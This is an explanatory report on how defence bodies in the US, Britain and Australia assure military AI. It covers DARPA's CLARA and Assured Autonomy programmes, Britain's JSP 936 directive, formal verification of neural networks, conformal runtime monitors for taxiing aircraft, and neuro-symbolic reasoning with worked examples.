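# Socio-technical and algorithmic assurance of military AI in Australia, Britain and the United States

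## What assurance means in military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect objects in surveillance images, plan supply runs, steer uncrewed vehicles and draft paperwork. Before a commander relies on such a system, someone has to show that there are good reasons to rely on it. Engineers call this work assurance. They also use the word for its result, which is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use, together with the supporting evidence. Official bodies differ over what that evidence should consist of.

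In February 2026, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, opened bidding on CLARA, a programme to join machine learning to software that reasons by explicit logical rules. The call for proposals, as quoted in DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), equates assurance with "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", and bases both on automated logical proofs. The programme's manager, Grosof (2026), defined both terms for prospective bidders in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*. Verifiability means that a machine checks the correctness of the system's outputs by proving them. Explainability means that a human, ideally an expert in the subject with no training in logic, can follow the reasoning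 and edit the knowledge behind it. His example was a pilot system in banking that answered questions about a Federal Reserve regulation and attached to each answer a proof that a compliance officer could read.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, uses "dependability" where DARPA uses "assurance". It defines dependability (paragraph 6) as how far a user can rely on a system to operate safely, securely and correctly "within a given context", which includes the mission, the role of humans, the environment and the system's own constraints. The ministry sets no scale of dependability, but wants confidence in a system to be proportionate to how much people rely on it. Risk owners, the named people who accept responsibility for any remaining risk, judge whether the evidence is adequate. Where the directive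 does use the term "assurance", the ministry keeps the traditional methods for software and adds an overlay for AI. It accepts that some systems can tolerate wrong individual outputs as long as the overall outcome is acceptable.

An exchange between DARPA and its bidders shows how the two definitions differ. One of Grosof's examples of a safeguard built into a model is a rule against striking a target too close to a school bus. A bidder asked how probable it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before the system should allow a school bus within an attack target. DARPA replied that the programme focused on inferences that carry probabilities and on information about those probabilities, such as interval bounds. That reply is sensible for a programme funding reasoning software, but it leaves somebody else to set the threshold. Under the British definition, a risk owner would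 presumably have to be satisfied, among other things, about who set the threshold and on what authority.

The British approach pays attention to people, but it asks for less insight into any single output than CLARA does. CLARA is meant to support its answers with proofs. The Ministry of Defence accepts that it can be difficult or impossible to explain a single decision of a machine-learning system in human terms, and it emphasises tests that reveal the overall level of risk. DARPA's phrase "to humans" does not necessarily mean studies of human readers either. When another bidder asked whether the proofs would be enough to establish explainability, or whether teams should plan to seek approval for research on human subjects, DARPA said it did not expect any team except the independent evaluators to need such approval.

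CLARA's definition is a fairly pure example of algorithmic assurance, which relies mainly on proofs, statistical bounds or automatic checks on the system itself. Grosof calls the programme's intended product an "algorithmic foundation". JSP 936, the British directive, leans towards socio-technical assurance, which covers the system together with its operators, organisation, law and setting, but it also requires technical verification.

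### The basic terms

A program that marks possible mines in sonar images of the seabed can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its core is a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, in this case thousands of images in which people had already labelled the mines. DARPA calls this a "learning-enabled component". *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA's description of an earlier programme, explains why such components gave engineers trouble. Builders of safety-critical systems used to follow strict standards during development and then demonstrate compliance by testing. Those standards mostly assumed a human in the loop, and the usual methods assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service.

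Verification shows that a system meets its requirements, and validation shows that it meets the user's needs. Suppose the contract for the sonar program requires it to find nine in ten of the mines in a reference set of images. The program passes verification if it does so, but it fails validation if it also marks every lobster pot in the bay and divers lose a week inspecting them.

Test and evaluation means running a system under chosen conditions and judging the results. For the sonar, this might involve towing it over dummy mines on sand, on mud and in rough water, and counting the mines it misses. When a system has a learned component, nobody can test every case. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee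 the behaviour, and that testers can need more data than it is feasible to collect.

Since no single test is enough, engineers assemble an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The claim might be that the sonar program is good enough to determine where divers look first. The evidence would include the sea trials and the records of where the training images came from. It might also include facts about how the navy uses the software, such as a standing order that no ship enters a channel based on the program's output alone.

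A claim of this kind holds only within an operational design domain, the conditions that engineers designed a system for and have shown it works in. For the sonar program, these could be a sandy seabed, depths of less than fifty metres and one make of sonar. The Ministry of Defence warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its domain, and that it may make errors even inside it. When the ministry buys a civilian robot, it requires staff to identify the "military delta", the gap between the conditions the maker had in mind and those of military use, where an adversary may try to make the robot fail.

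General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. Developers train a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, for many tasks, and people can use it for others that the developers never specified. The same model might shorten a sonar manual and summarise intelligence reports. JSP 936 covers language models in personnel applications but exempts common office tools where the risk from the resulting material is low, so one model can fall inside or outside the directive depending on its use. DARPA counts language models as a kind of neural network and allows them as components in CLARA. However, DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) describes industry systems that add reasoning components to a language model as typically weak in assurance.

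How to assure such models has become a pressing question for Britain. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to all staff, the Ministry of Defence's leaders aim to make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, available as soon as possible at every level of classification. They also plan to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to quickly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". An evaluation for any task seems unlikely to satisfy a directive that defines dependability within a given context, unless somebody repeats part of it for each use.

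### Who funds, who advises and who makes the rules

DARPA says it takes ideas as far as proof of concept, and that partners outside the agency lead in putting them into use. It does not carry out the research itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), the agency has no laboratories and works mainly through contracts with companies, universities, non-profit organisations and federal laboratories. About a hundred programme managers ran its projects at that time. They generally stay for three to five years, have wide freedom to start and stop work, and operate in a culture that tolerates failure.

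A DARPA programme's definition of assurance is therefore closer to one manager's research bet than to a doctrine, and definitions differ between programmes. Assured Autonomy aimed for "continual assurance", in which engineers would give a provisional assurance of safety and correct function at design time, then monitor and update it as the system and its surroundings changed. This is much closer to the British concern with a system's whole life than CLARA's definition is. CLARA is also small and at an early stage. It is basic research, a category that received 15 per cent of DARPA's funding in 2021, and no team can receive more than $2 million over the programme's two years.

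Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence, staffed mainly by scientists and engineers, that recovers its cash operating costs by charging its customers (Ministry of Defence, *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl)*, 2025). Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* puts the workforce at around 4,800. Much of Dstl's research is for customers inside the ministry who have decisions to make.

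The same holds for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), which the Australian Department of Defence presents as the country's second-largest national science agency. DSTG's *Our role* lists its core roles as expert and impartial advice and support for operations, for the current force and for the purchase of future equipment. People who may soon have to use a particular machine ask DSTG's scientists whether a particular force should rely on it.

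Defence ministries issue the binding rules. The British Ministry of Defence calls the first part of JSP 936 its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. The document uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, and it applies to all ministry staff at every stage of a system's life. The US defence department, now styled the Department of War, also issues policy that binds its own personnel, but no DARPA programme does so.

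### Why the comparison can mislead

CLARA emphasises proofs and JSP 936 emphasises procedures, but this difference tells us little about what Americans and the British trust. What each document leaves out may reflect the job of the body that wrote it. CLARA comes from a research agency, which funds work on methods that do not yet exist, so its papers focus on the mathematics still to be developed and say little about who formally accepts the risk. JSP 936 comes from a ministry, which regulates what its staff do now and cannot order them to use a method of proof that nobody has invented.

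The best evidence for this caution comes from the United States. Kapusta and colleagues worked in the defence department's own AI office and at two research organisations, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Their framework, which is a proposal and not a binding rule, combines safety, security, legal and performance evidence in an assurance case. Their definition differs from the British one in little except wording. Both they and the British ministry were working out how to get systems into service, and that shared task seems to have mattered more than the difference in nationality.

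The same caution applies to Britain. The Ministry of Defence describes its directive, JSP 936, as in many ways an "aiming point", with many of the supporting tools still in development. The directive's frequent use of "must" therefore doesn't mean that the ministry already does everything in it. Comparing a British aspiration with an American laboratory result would unduly favour one country or the other, depending on which the reader values more.

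It is fairer to compare DARPA's research programmes with the work of Dstl and DSTG, and the British policy directive, JSP 936, with the policy of the US defence department. Even then the match is imperfect, because JSP 936 also covers scientific research from its earliest stages, so British research teams work under ethical rules that their own ministry wrote. Some British research is about those rules. For example, Dstl helped to make an online discussion tool, with an entry on *JSP 936*, to get project teams talking about the ministry's ethical principles. The tool is not binding and counts as research in this comparison.

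Careful matching will probably shrink the contrast but not remove it. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service listed how DARPA brings ethical, legal and social considerations into its projects as an issue Congress might want to examine, so their relative weight at DARPA was already under discussion in Washington.

If a difference of emphasis does remain, the next questions are which conception better anticipated the risks of general-purpose models, and why Australia and Britain, the smaller allies, chose as they did. Such models are difficult for both conceptions. A proof of correct behaviour requires a precise definition of that behaviour, which nobody has written for a model that people use for all kinds of tasks, and a judgement about context requires the context to stay the same. As for the allies' choice, scientists whose main job is to advise armed forces on equipment would face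 questions about operators and law on almost any budget, so money may not fully explain it, even though DARPA alone had an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year.

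## Proofs and runtime monitors for learned components

In August 2017, more than eight years before CLARA, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a research programme on vehicles that use learned components to help them steer or navigate. It was planned to run in three phases from 2018 to 2022. Its teams had to apply their proofs and monitors to an aircraft, an army off-road vehicle and an underwater robot, so it offers a better example of algorithmic assurance on real machines than CLARA can so far.

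In DARPA's briefing to bidders, the programme's "continual assurance" is based on conditional evidence. For example, a team might show that a camera network measures an aircraft's position on a taxiway to within a metre, but only in clear daylight. That result supports a safety claim only while those conditions last, so something on board has to check the light. The programme paid for four kinds of work: methods of proof and testing at design time, monitors for use during operation, assurance cases that software could re-evaluate as conditions changed, and vehicles for testing all of these.

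### Why the older standards did not fit

The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires a developer to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Showing that it does nothing else is harder. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that engineers normally write tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that no test has run, since it may contain a function that nobody asked for.

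This coverage check doesn't work for a neural network, which performs almost the same multiplications on every input. A few images can exercise all the code without revealing anything about unexpected behaviour. Cofer (2023) argues in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that full coverage is too easy to reach. The standard also expects engineers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but no single weight in a network corresponds to a designer's decision.

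One could instead drive the vehicle until its accident record matches a human's. DARPA (2017) rejected this as a sole basis for assurance. Its briefing to bidders cited a RAND Corporation estimate that such a demonstration would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but in DARPA's view it gives very little confidence about rare and severe events. Sandeep Neema, the programme's manager, therefore wanted evidence that a system met explicitly stated safety goals. He estimated that 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials were needed, and one of his illustrative targets was to cut that number by a factor of 1,000 by the last phase.

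In the best-documented demonstration, the network that steered the taxiing aircraft learned offline from labelled images, according to *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020). In operation, it was mainly the camera's view that changed. DARPA's complaint that the old methods made no allowance for learning in service therefore mattered less than the announcement suggests, at least for this demonstration.

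### Proving that outputs stay within bounds

To formally verify a network f, an engineer defines a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is that f(x) is in Y for every x in X, so a single counterexample refutes it.

A toy network with two neurons shows how such a proof works. Let x be an aircraft's distance in metres to the right of the centreline, and let y be the number of degrees by which the network steers left:

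h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Each neuron is a ReLU, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. This is the most common type in networks that people try to verify. Suppose that x runs from 0 to 2 metres, and that the safety rule forbids steering by more than 3 degrees to either side. Interval arithmetic calculates bounds on the network's output for the whole range at once. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. For the second, x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y can be no smaller than 0 − 1 = −1 and no larger than 2 − 0 = 2. Both bounds are within the limit, so the rule holds for every x in the range, including values that are never tested.

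With a tighter limit of 1.5 degrees, the proof fails because the interval still reaches 2, even though the network meets the limit. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, so it pairs h₁ = 2, which requires x = 2, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be 1 or less. Splitting the problem at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on, fixes this. When x is at most 1, that neuron is off and y = x, which is between 0 and 1. When x is at least 1, it is on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The network therefore never steers by more than 1 degree, which is within the tighter limit.

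That split doubled the number of cases. The first neuron didn't need to be split because it is on (or exactly at zero) throughout the range. A network with n neurons that might be either on or off can require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good tools avoid most of these cases by computing tighter bounds, which show that many neurons are always on or always off, and by splitting the most useful neurons first.

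No known method can verify every network quickly, and there is strong reason to doubt that one exists. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that translate logic puzzles into networks with one hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

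The usual benchmark for verification is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. A typical property, given by Genin, Papusha and colleagues in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, is that the network should not raise an alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. When researchers first checked the ten standard properties, some proofs took seconds, others took days and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

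### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020, and its test problems are the best public guide to what the tools can attempt. These four come from the 2026 edition, as Ladner and colleagues describe it:

| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The turning advice obeys a stated rule |
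| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | Steering stays close to a simpler model |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | A tiny change to an image leaves its label the same |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | A tiny change to an image leaves its label the same |

The claims to be verified about VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, are narrow. Each concerns one particular photograph, and some allow only a single pixel to change. There are 18 claims, with an average of 20 minutes for each. A problem's inclusion in the competition means that tools may attempt it, not that they can solve it. VGG-16 was also the largest network in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and its problem set dates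 from 2022.

Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, are harder to verify than other networks of similar size. The researchers who proposed the two transformers in the competition cut them down to two or three layers so that tools might be able to verify them, and the smaller networks label only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. There is also a language benchmark, which covers harmful medical advice and chatbots that should admit to being machines. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools then verify only the small classifier, with 128 hidden neurons, that takes the list as input, not the language model itself.

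Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University measured how long exact proofs take on harder problems. He trained image classifiers with methods that make them provably robust, then gave the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 claims. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5 per cent, though the figure for one network was 14 per cent. That network labelled 85 per cent of clean images correctly, but the tool could prove the label safe for only 60 per cent when every pixel could shift by up to two steps out of 255. An armed force that wanted such a guarantee would have to decide what to do about the 25 per cent of images that were labelled correctly but not proved safe.

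Verifiers are programs and may contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and some of its problems exist only to catch tools that claim false proofs. This precaution has become more important, since the runner-up in 2026 was a verifier that its makers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold when the network runs.

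My reading of these results would be too generous if it rested on parameter counts, and the report's comparison needs a better yardstick.

The number and meaning of the inputs matter more. Tools can prove that a controller that reads a few well-defined quantities obeys useful rules over its whole range of operation. For a network that processes camera images, they mostly prove that small disturbances to chosen images do no harm. In 2023, Cofer likewise thought that simple networks with a handful of numerical inputs could meet even the strictest aviation requirements, but that complex vision networks could not yet do so.

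### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Because no proof covers everything a camera may see, a team at Vanderbilt University built runtime monitors that estimate whether a new image resembles the training data. The monitors use conformal prediction, which requires no knowledge of how the network works inside.

The engineers first set aside n calibration images, which come from the same source as the training images but play no part in training. They give each one a strangeness score. In one version, which Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes, a second network compresses the image and rebuilds it, and the score is the error in the rebuilt copy. Familiar scenes come out well and odd ones badly. When a new image arrives, the monitor scores it, counts the k calibration images that are at least as strange, and computes

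p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

Take n = 99. If the new image is stranger than all the calibration images, k = 0 and p = 1/100 = 0.01. If 49 of them are at least as strange, p = 50/100 = 0.5. Now let the monitor raise an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less, which means whenever k is 4 or less. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. Its chance of being among the five strangest, and so of causing a false alarm, is at most 5 per cent. (Koutsoukos's slides use the plain fraction k/n. Adding the ones counts the new image itself and prevents a p of zero, which would wrongly suggest that a familiar image could never score so high.)

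The 5 per cent applies only to familiar images and doesn't limit how often the monitor misses a hazard. For example, if a man in dark overalls stepped onto the taxiway, the second network might still rebuild the scene quite well, and p might come out at 0.4. The main network can also be wrong about an ordinary image.

The guarantee also requires the new data and the calibration data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new images together must not change the probabilities. Video breaks this condition because each frame looks much like the last. An adversary who chooses what the camera sees breaks it too, but the programme promised to guarantee safety properties "in adversarial environments".

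At 20 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent produces about one false alarm every second. Koutsoukos's monitor therefore combines many p-values into one running score, which starts at 1 and grows when small values cluster. Two values of 0.01 raise it to about 25, while two values of 0.5 lower it to about 0.5. For video, one variant uses a short window of frames and assumes that they are exchangeable within it. Engineers then tune the final alarm threshold on data, so the false-alarm rate is a measured value rather than the bound given by the formula.

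The team tested a version of this on airport photographs from Boeing, treating people as the unknown class. They trained on 23,403 images of aircraft and ground vehicles and calibrated on 5,841 more. The test set held 3,249 familiar images and 1,135 with people in them. The area under the curve was about 0.85, which means that, given one image of each kind, the monitor would rate the one with people as less familiar about 85 per cent of the time. That is well above chance, but few airports would rely on it alone to protect people on the runway.

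### A simple controller that takes over

Cofer's team at Collins assumed that the network would sometimes misbehave. They relied on it for performance and on simpler software around it for safety, following ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for drones with complex functions.

On the taxiing aircraft, the network steers while three conventional monitors estimate the distance from the centreline. One uses GPS, one detects the painted line with ordinary image processing, and one adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now.

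The slow command shortens the distance the aircraft needs to stop, which grows with the square of its speed. As an illustration, an aircraft that needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second needs only about 6 from half that speed. If it is pointing 6 degrees off course, it drifts 2.6 metres sideways while stopping in the first case and about 0.65 in the second. Slowing down also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids unnecessary halts on a runway.

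The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the code meets those specifications. The proofs cover the switching logic, but they assume that the sensors' error estimates are accurate and that the brakes work as modelled.

Cofer himself raised the more general worry of whether engineers can always build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, since a stationary aircraft is usually safe and GPS is a good check. But if GPS alone does the job better than the network, the network is presumably there for when GPS is missing, and a military user has to expect jamming. Without GPS, the design relies on the painted line, and if that disappears too, on inertial estimates that get worse with time.

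### Assurance cases that software can check

An assurance case is traditionally a document that reviewers read and approve. The programme aimed to produce one that a computer could check, and eventually re-check during a mission.

In the taxiing work, engineers described the aircraft's systems in a modelling language and gave each component a contract stating the component's assumptions and guarantees. A tool called AGREE checked whether the contracts were compatible. For example, if the GPS monitor guarantees an error below half a metre when reception is good, and the contingency manager guarantees a timely halt when its position estimate is that accurate, AGREE can confirm that the wheels stay on the pavement when reception is good. A second tool, Resolute, assembled the assurance case from the same model and linked each claim to the evidence for it.

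This makes a gap in the reasoning harder to miss, but it doesn't show that the half-metre figure is true or that the engineers thought of every hazard. The running version is also linked to the monitors, so if reception fails, the evidence that depended on it lapses, along with every claim built on that evidence. DARPA's illustrative targets were an assurance case with 10 pieces of conditional evidence in the first phase and 1,000 in the last, with monitors that used no more than 10 per cent of the vehicle's computing resources.

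### Steering an aircraft by camera

The taxiing demonstration combined most of these parts. A camera on the wing of an unmanned aircraft produced three-colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per frame. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* describes a network of roughly 100 layers and more than two million parameters that used each frame to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A conventional controller steered the aircraft.

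To provoke a failure, Cofer's team took a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. With the safety software active, a monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They repeated the test at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images, and the system slowed or stopped the aircraft when it predicted too large an error. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, so the tests show that the mechanism can work but not how reliably.

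DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) also reports a live exercise with a small test aircraft, in which the software detected an obstacle and steered around it, and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera or added noise to its feed.

None of this proved that the camera network estimates positions correctly. Such a proof is hard partly because it needs so much computing power, but just as much because nobody can write down the set X of all images that a taxiway might produce. Researchers have found two ways around the problem of defining X. The first replaces the camera with an image generator controlled by a few numbers. The taxiing problem in the verification competition uses two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the scene. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce, but it applies to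 real camera images only to the extent that the generator reproduces them accurately.

The second works backwards from the safety of the whole system to what the network must deliver. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies it to a 24-layer network for taxiing aircraft, using two safety properties from an industry partner. The analysis uses simplified, discrete-step models of the controller and aircraft. Someone must still show that the network satisfies the resulting assumptions, or monitor whether it does in use.

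### Underwater, on land and in the air

The underwater project had a similar design, but fewer figures from it are public. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a vehicle that had to inspect structures on the seafloor without a map. DARPA reports that the vehicle finished safely with only basic guidance and used significantly less time and energy, but does not say how much less. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes the project's tools, which combined conformal monitors, assurance cases and proofs about neural networks. One of the project's goals was to verify networks such as VGG-16 in under an hour. On land, HRL Laboratories gave an army vehicle a learned component that separated ground from obstacles in laser scans, and verified some of the component's mathematical properties.

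The second phase moved on to collision avoidance in flight, where the aircraft cannot simply stop and the fallback has to be another flight planner. Cofer's 2023 talk describes an analysis of Boeing's avoidance network with Marabou, a verification tool. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This may be the programme's best argument for formal verification, because ordinary testing could easily have missed this dangerous gap. The team also tested a deliberately defective network behind the runtime safety software, and Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* reports a flight demonstration of that approach. Its safety goal depended on assumptions about how other traffic behaves.

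### What became of the tools

DARPA had promised public tools for commercial and military use, and some are still being developed. NNV, Vanderbilt's verifier, came fifth of thirteen in the 2026 competition, and n2v, its new open-source successor, came eighth. Both now include a conformal method for networks and input sets too large for their other techniques, but it provides only probabilistic guarantees, not proofs.

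Adoption by armed forces is harder to trace. After the first phase, Neema said that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023), which had a co-author at the US Army's research laboratory, credited the programme with advancing both formal methods and runtime monitoring. It added that the remaining gaps would stay unclear until people worked out how such methods fit into the wider process of engineering and buying a system.

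The record is clearer in civil aviation. In 2023 Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a joint study of formal methods as a way to meet certification objectives for machine learning. Its test case was a network that estimates an aircraft component's remaining life, which is far easier to specify than the camera view from a wing.

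## Checkable logic and measured capability in later DARPA programmes

The Assured Autonomy teams mostly left the trained network unchanged and added proofs and monitors. DARPA's later work on combining learning with logic begins with the system's design. If part of the reasoning consists of explicit rules, a machine can check that part even when the rest is a neural network.

An early example is Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), for which DARPA sought proposals in June 2022. "Neuro-symbolic" systems join neural networks to software that applies rules to named facts, such as "the bridge is open". DARPA (2022) said it wanted both because learned components lack transparency and robustness, while purely rule-based systems can be assured but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. The programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, defined trust informally in DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard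 AI Questions* (2023) as confidence that a system can perform "an underspecified task". That goal is awkward for a method that relies on proof, because a proof needs a specification.

DARPA's budget for ANSR rose from $9.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million for 2026. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) interprets the drop as a sign that the programme is probably close to finishing. No programme-wide evaluation appears to be public.

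### CLARA's case against added-on logic

CLARA followed in 2026, prompted by a more specific complaint that industry tacks reasoning tools onto language models. When a bidder asked how to tell this apart from what DARPA wanted, DARPA answered that tacked-on logic is often a learned model sending requests to an external reasoner. In CLARA, logic has to be "in the guts" of the learned model, both in training and when the model produces answers.

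Suppose a planner asks a language model whether a convoy can reach a depot by dawn. The model writes a query for a route solver, and the solver answers it correctly. The solver's proof covers only this step, and the model may still have left a closed bridge out of the query or may misreport the answer.

Logic applied from outside the model can do better than this, though. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that pair a language model with a program that checks mathematical proofs. The program checks the finished proof, regardless of how the model produced it. The paper also describes "shielding", in which a separate layer compares each proposed action with a formal specification and blocks or repairs any that violate it. Both methods give guarantees, but only relative to what somebody has specified. DARPA's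 complaint therefore seems strongest against products in which nothing checks the final output. Where the output is checked, the main benefit of building the logic in is that people can trace how the system reached its answer and correct the rules it used.

There is some evidence that rules alone can work well. Grosof reported that his banking pilot was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual practice of 2015 and produced about a hundredth of the false alarms. However, he presented it as an example of rules, not of rules combined with learning, and banking regulations are already written in words. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, the solicitation described existing examples of the combination as giving only "preliminary hope" and having significant limitations.

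### Adding two handwritten digits

Grosof's example of a working combination was DeepProbLog, a programming language that adds probabilities and neural networks to logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules. Its standard demonstration is to add two handwritten digits. A neural network reads each image, and a rule then gives the sum:

if the first image shows A and the second shows B, the sum is A + B

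For each image, the network gives each of the ten digits a probability, and DeepProbLog uses these as the probabilities of logical facts, such as "the first image shows a 1". For example, the network might give the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 1 and 0.3 of being a 2, and the second image 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 2.

There are five ways for two digits to add up to 4. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) sets out the calculation for a related system: multiply the probabilities within each pair, then add up the pairs. Here only 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 have any probability, so

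P(sum is 4) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54

The sums 3 and 5 get 0.28 and 0.18, which brings the total to 1.

The same formula trains the network. Suppose the training data give only the correct sum, 4. Adding 0.01 to the first image's probability of being a 1 raises P(sum is 4) by 0.006, because the second image is a 3 with probability 0.6. Adding 0.01 to the first image's probability of being a 2 raises it by only 0.004. Training therefore favours reading the first image as a 1. Over thousands of pairs, the network can learn to read digits without individual labels.

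A user can see that the program's leading explanation for 4 is a 1 and a 3, and a machine can confirm that the rule gives 4 for those digits, but neither step confirms that the digits on the page are a 1 and a 3.

Researchers have begun to use the same device for more serious tasks. *Deep probabilistic logic programming for diagnostic reasoning from incomplete information*, a 2026 case study in stroke detection, describes a proof of concept in which a camera network supplies the probability of facial palsy to a set of diagnostic rules. Digit addition is very different from a military problem, and one CLARA bidder mentioned it as an example of a domain without depth. DARPA let the teams decide how much depth to aim for, but asked for a task relevant to its mission, with published scores to beat.

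### What an independence assumption saves

Adding two digits involves a hundred combinations. A supply planner might have 600 yes-or-no facts about whether each bridge is open, each truck runs and each depot has fuel. Describing every way these facts might depend on one another requires a probability for each combination of answers. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, far more than any computer could store.

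Grosof's answer is to give the facts structure. If they are divided into 60 clusters of ten, each cluster needs a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of its facts, so the whole description needs 60 × 1,024 = 61,440 numbers. (Strictly, each table needs one fewer, because its probabilities add up to 1.) Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination.

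The saving comes from assuming that the clusters are independent of one another. The ten facts within a cluster can depend on each other in any way, but the planner must learn nothing about the other 59 clusters from knowing everything about one. Grosof's slide labels this "conditional independence", a weaker condition in which things are independent once some further fact is known, but his formula as written contains no such fact.

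A textbook example in his backup slides shows the weaker condition. Two neighbours, John and Mary, tend to phone when a burglar alarm rings. Their calls aren't independent, because a call from John makes it more likely that the alarm is ringing, and therefore that Mary will call too. Once it's known whether the alarm is ringing, John's call doesn't change the probability that Mary will call. Including burglary and earthquake as possible causes of the alarm, the example has five yes-or-no facts. Specifying the probabilities of all their combinations takes 31 numbers in general, but only ten with the network of dependencies.

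The planner could use the same idea. If the clusters depend on each other only through the weather, which is either good or bad, two sets of tables are enough, one for each kind of weather. Together they contain about 123,000 numbers, still far fewer than 2⁶⁰⁰.

Getting the structure wrong can be dangerous, because a machine could verify every step of the arithmetic without revealing the error. Suppose two bridges in different clusters each have a 10 per cent chance of flooding. The chance of losing both is 1 per cent if they flood independently, but 10 per cent if they cross the same river and always flood together. In the second case, the planner's reserve route gives no protection against flooding.

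A bidder raised a version of this problem, pointing out that in real use the structure is often unknown or changes with the data. DARPA replied that learning the structure was one of the programme's technical challenges. It did not accept that teams must know the structure in advance, or that learning it would necessarily bring back the explosion in computing time. This is a reasonable bet for a research programme, but DARPA's reply did not provide a method for learning the structure.

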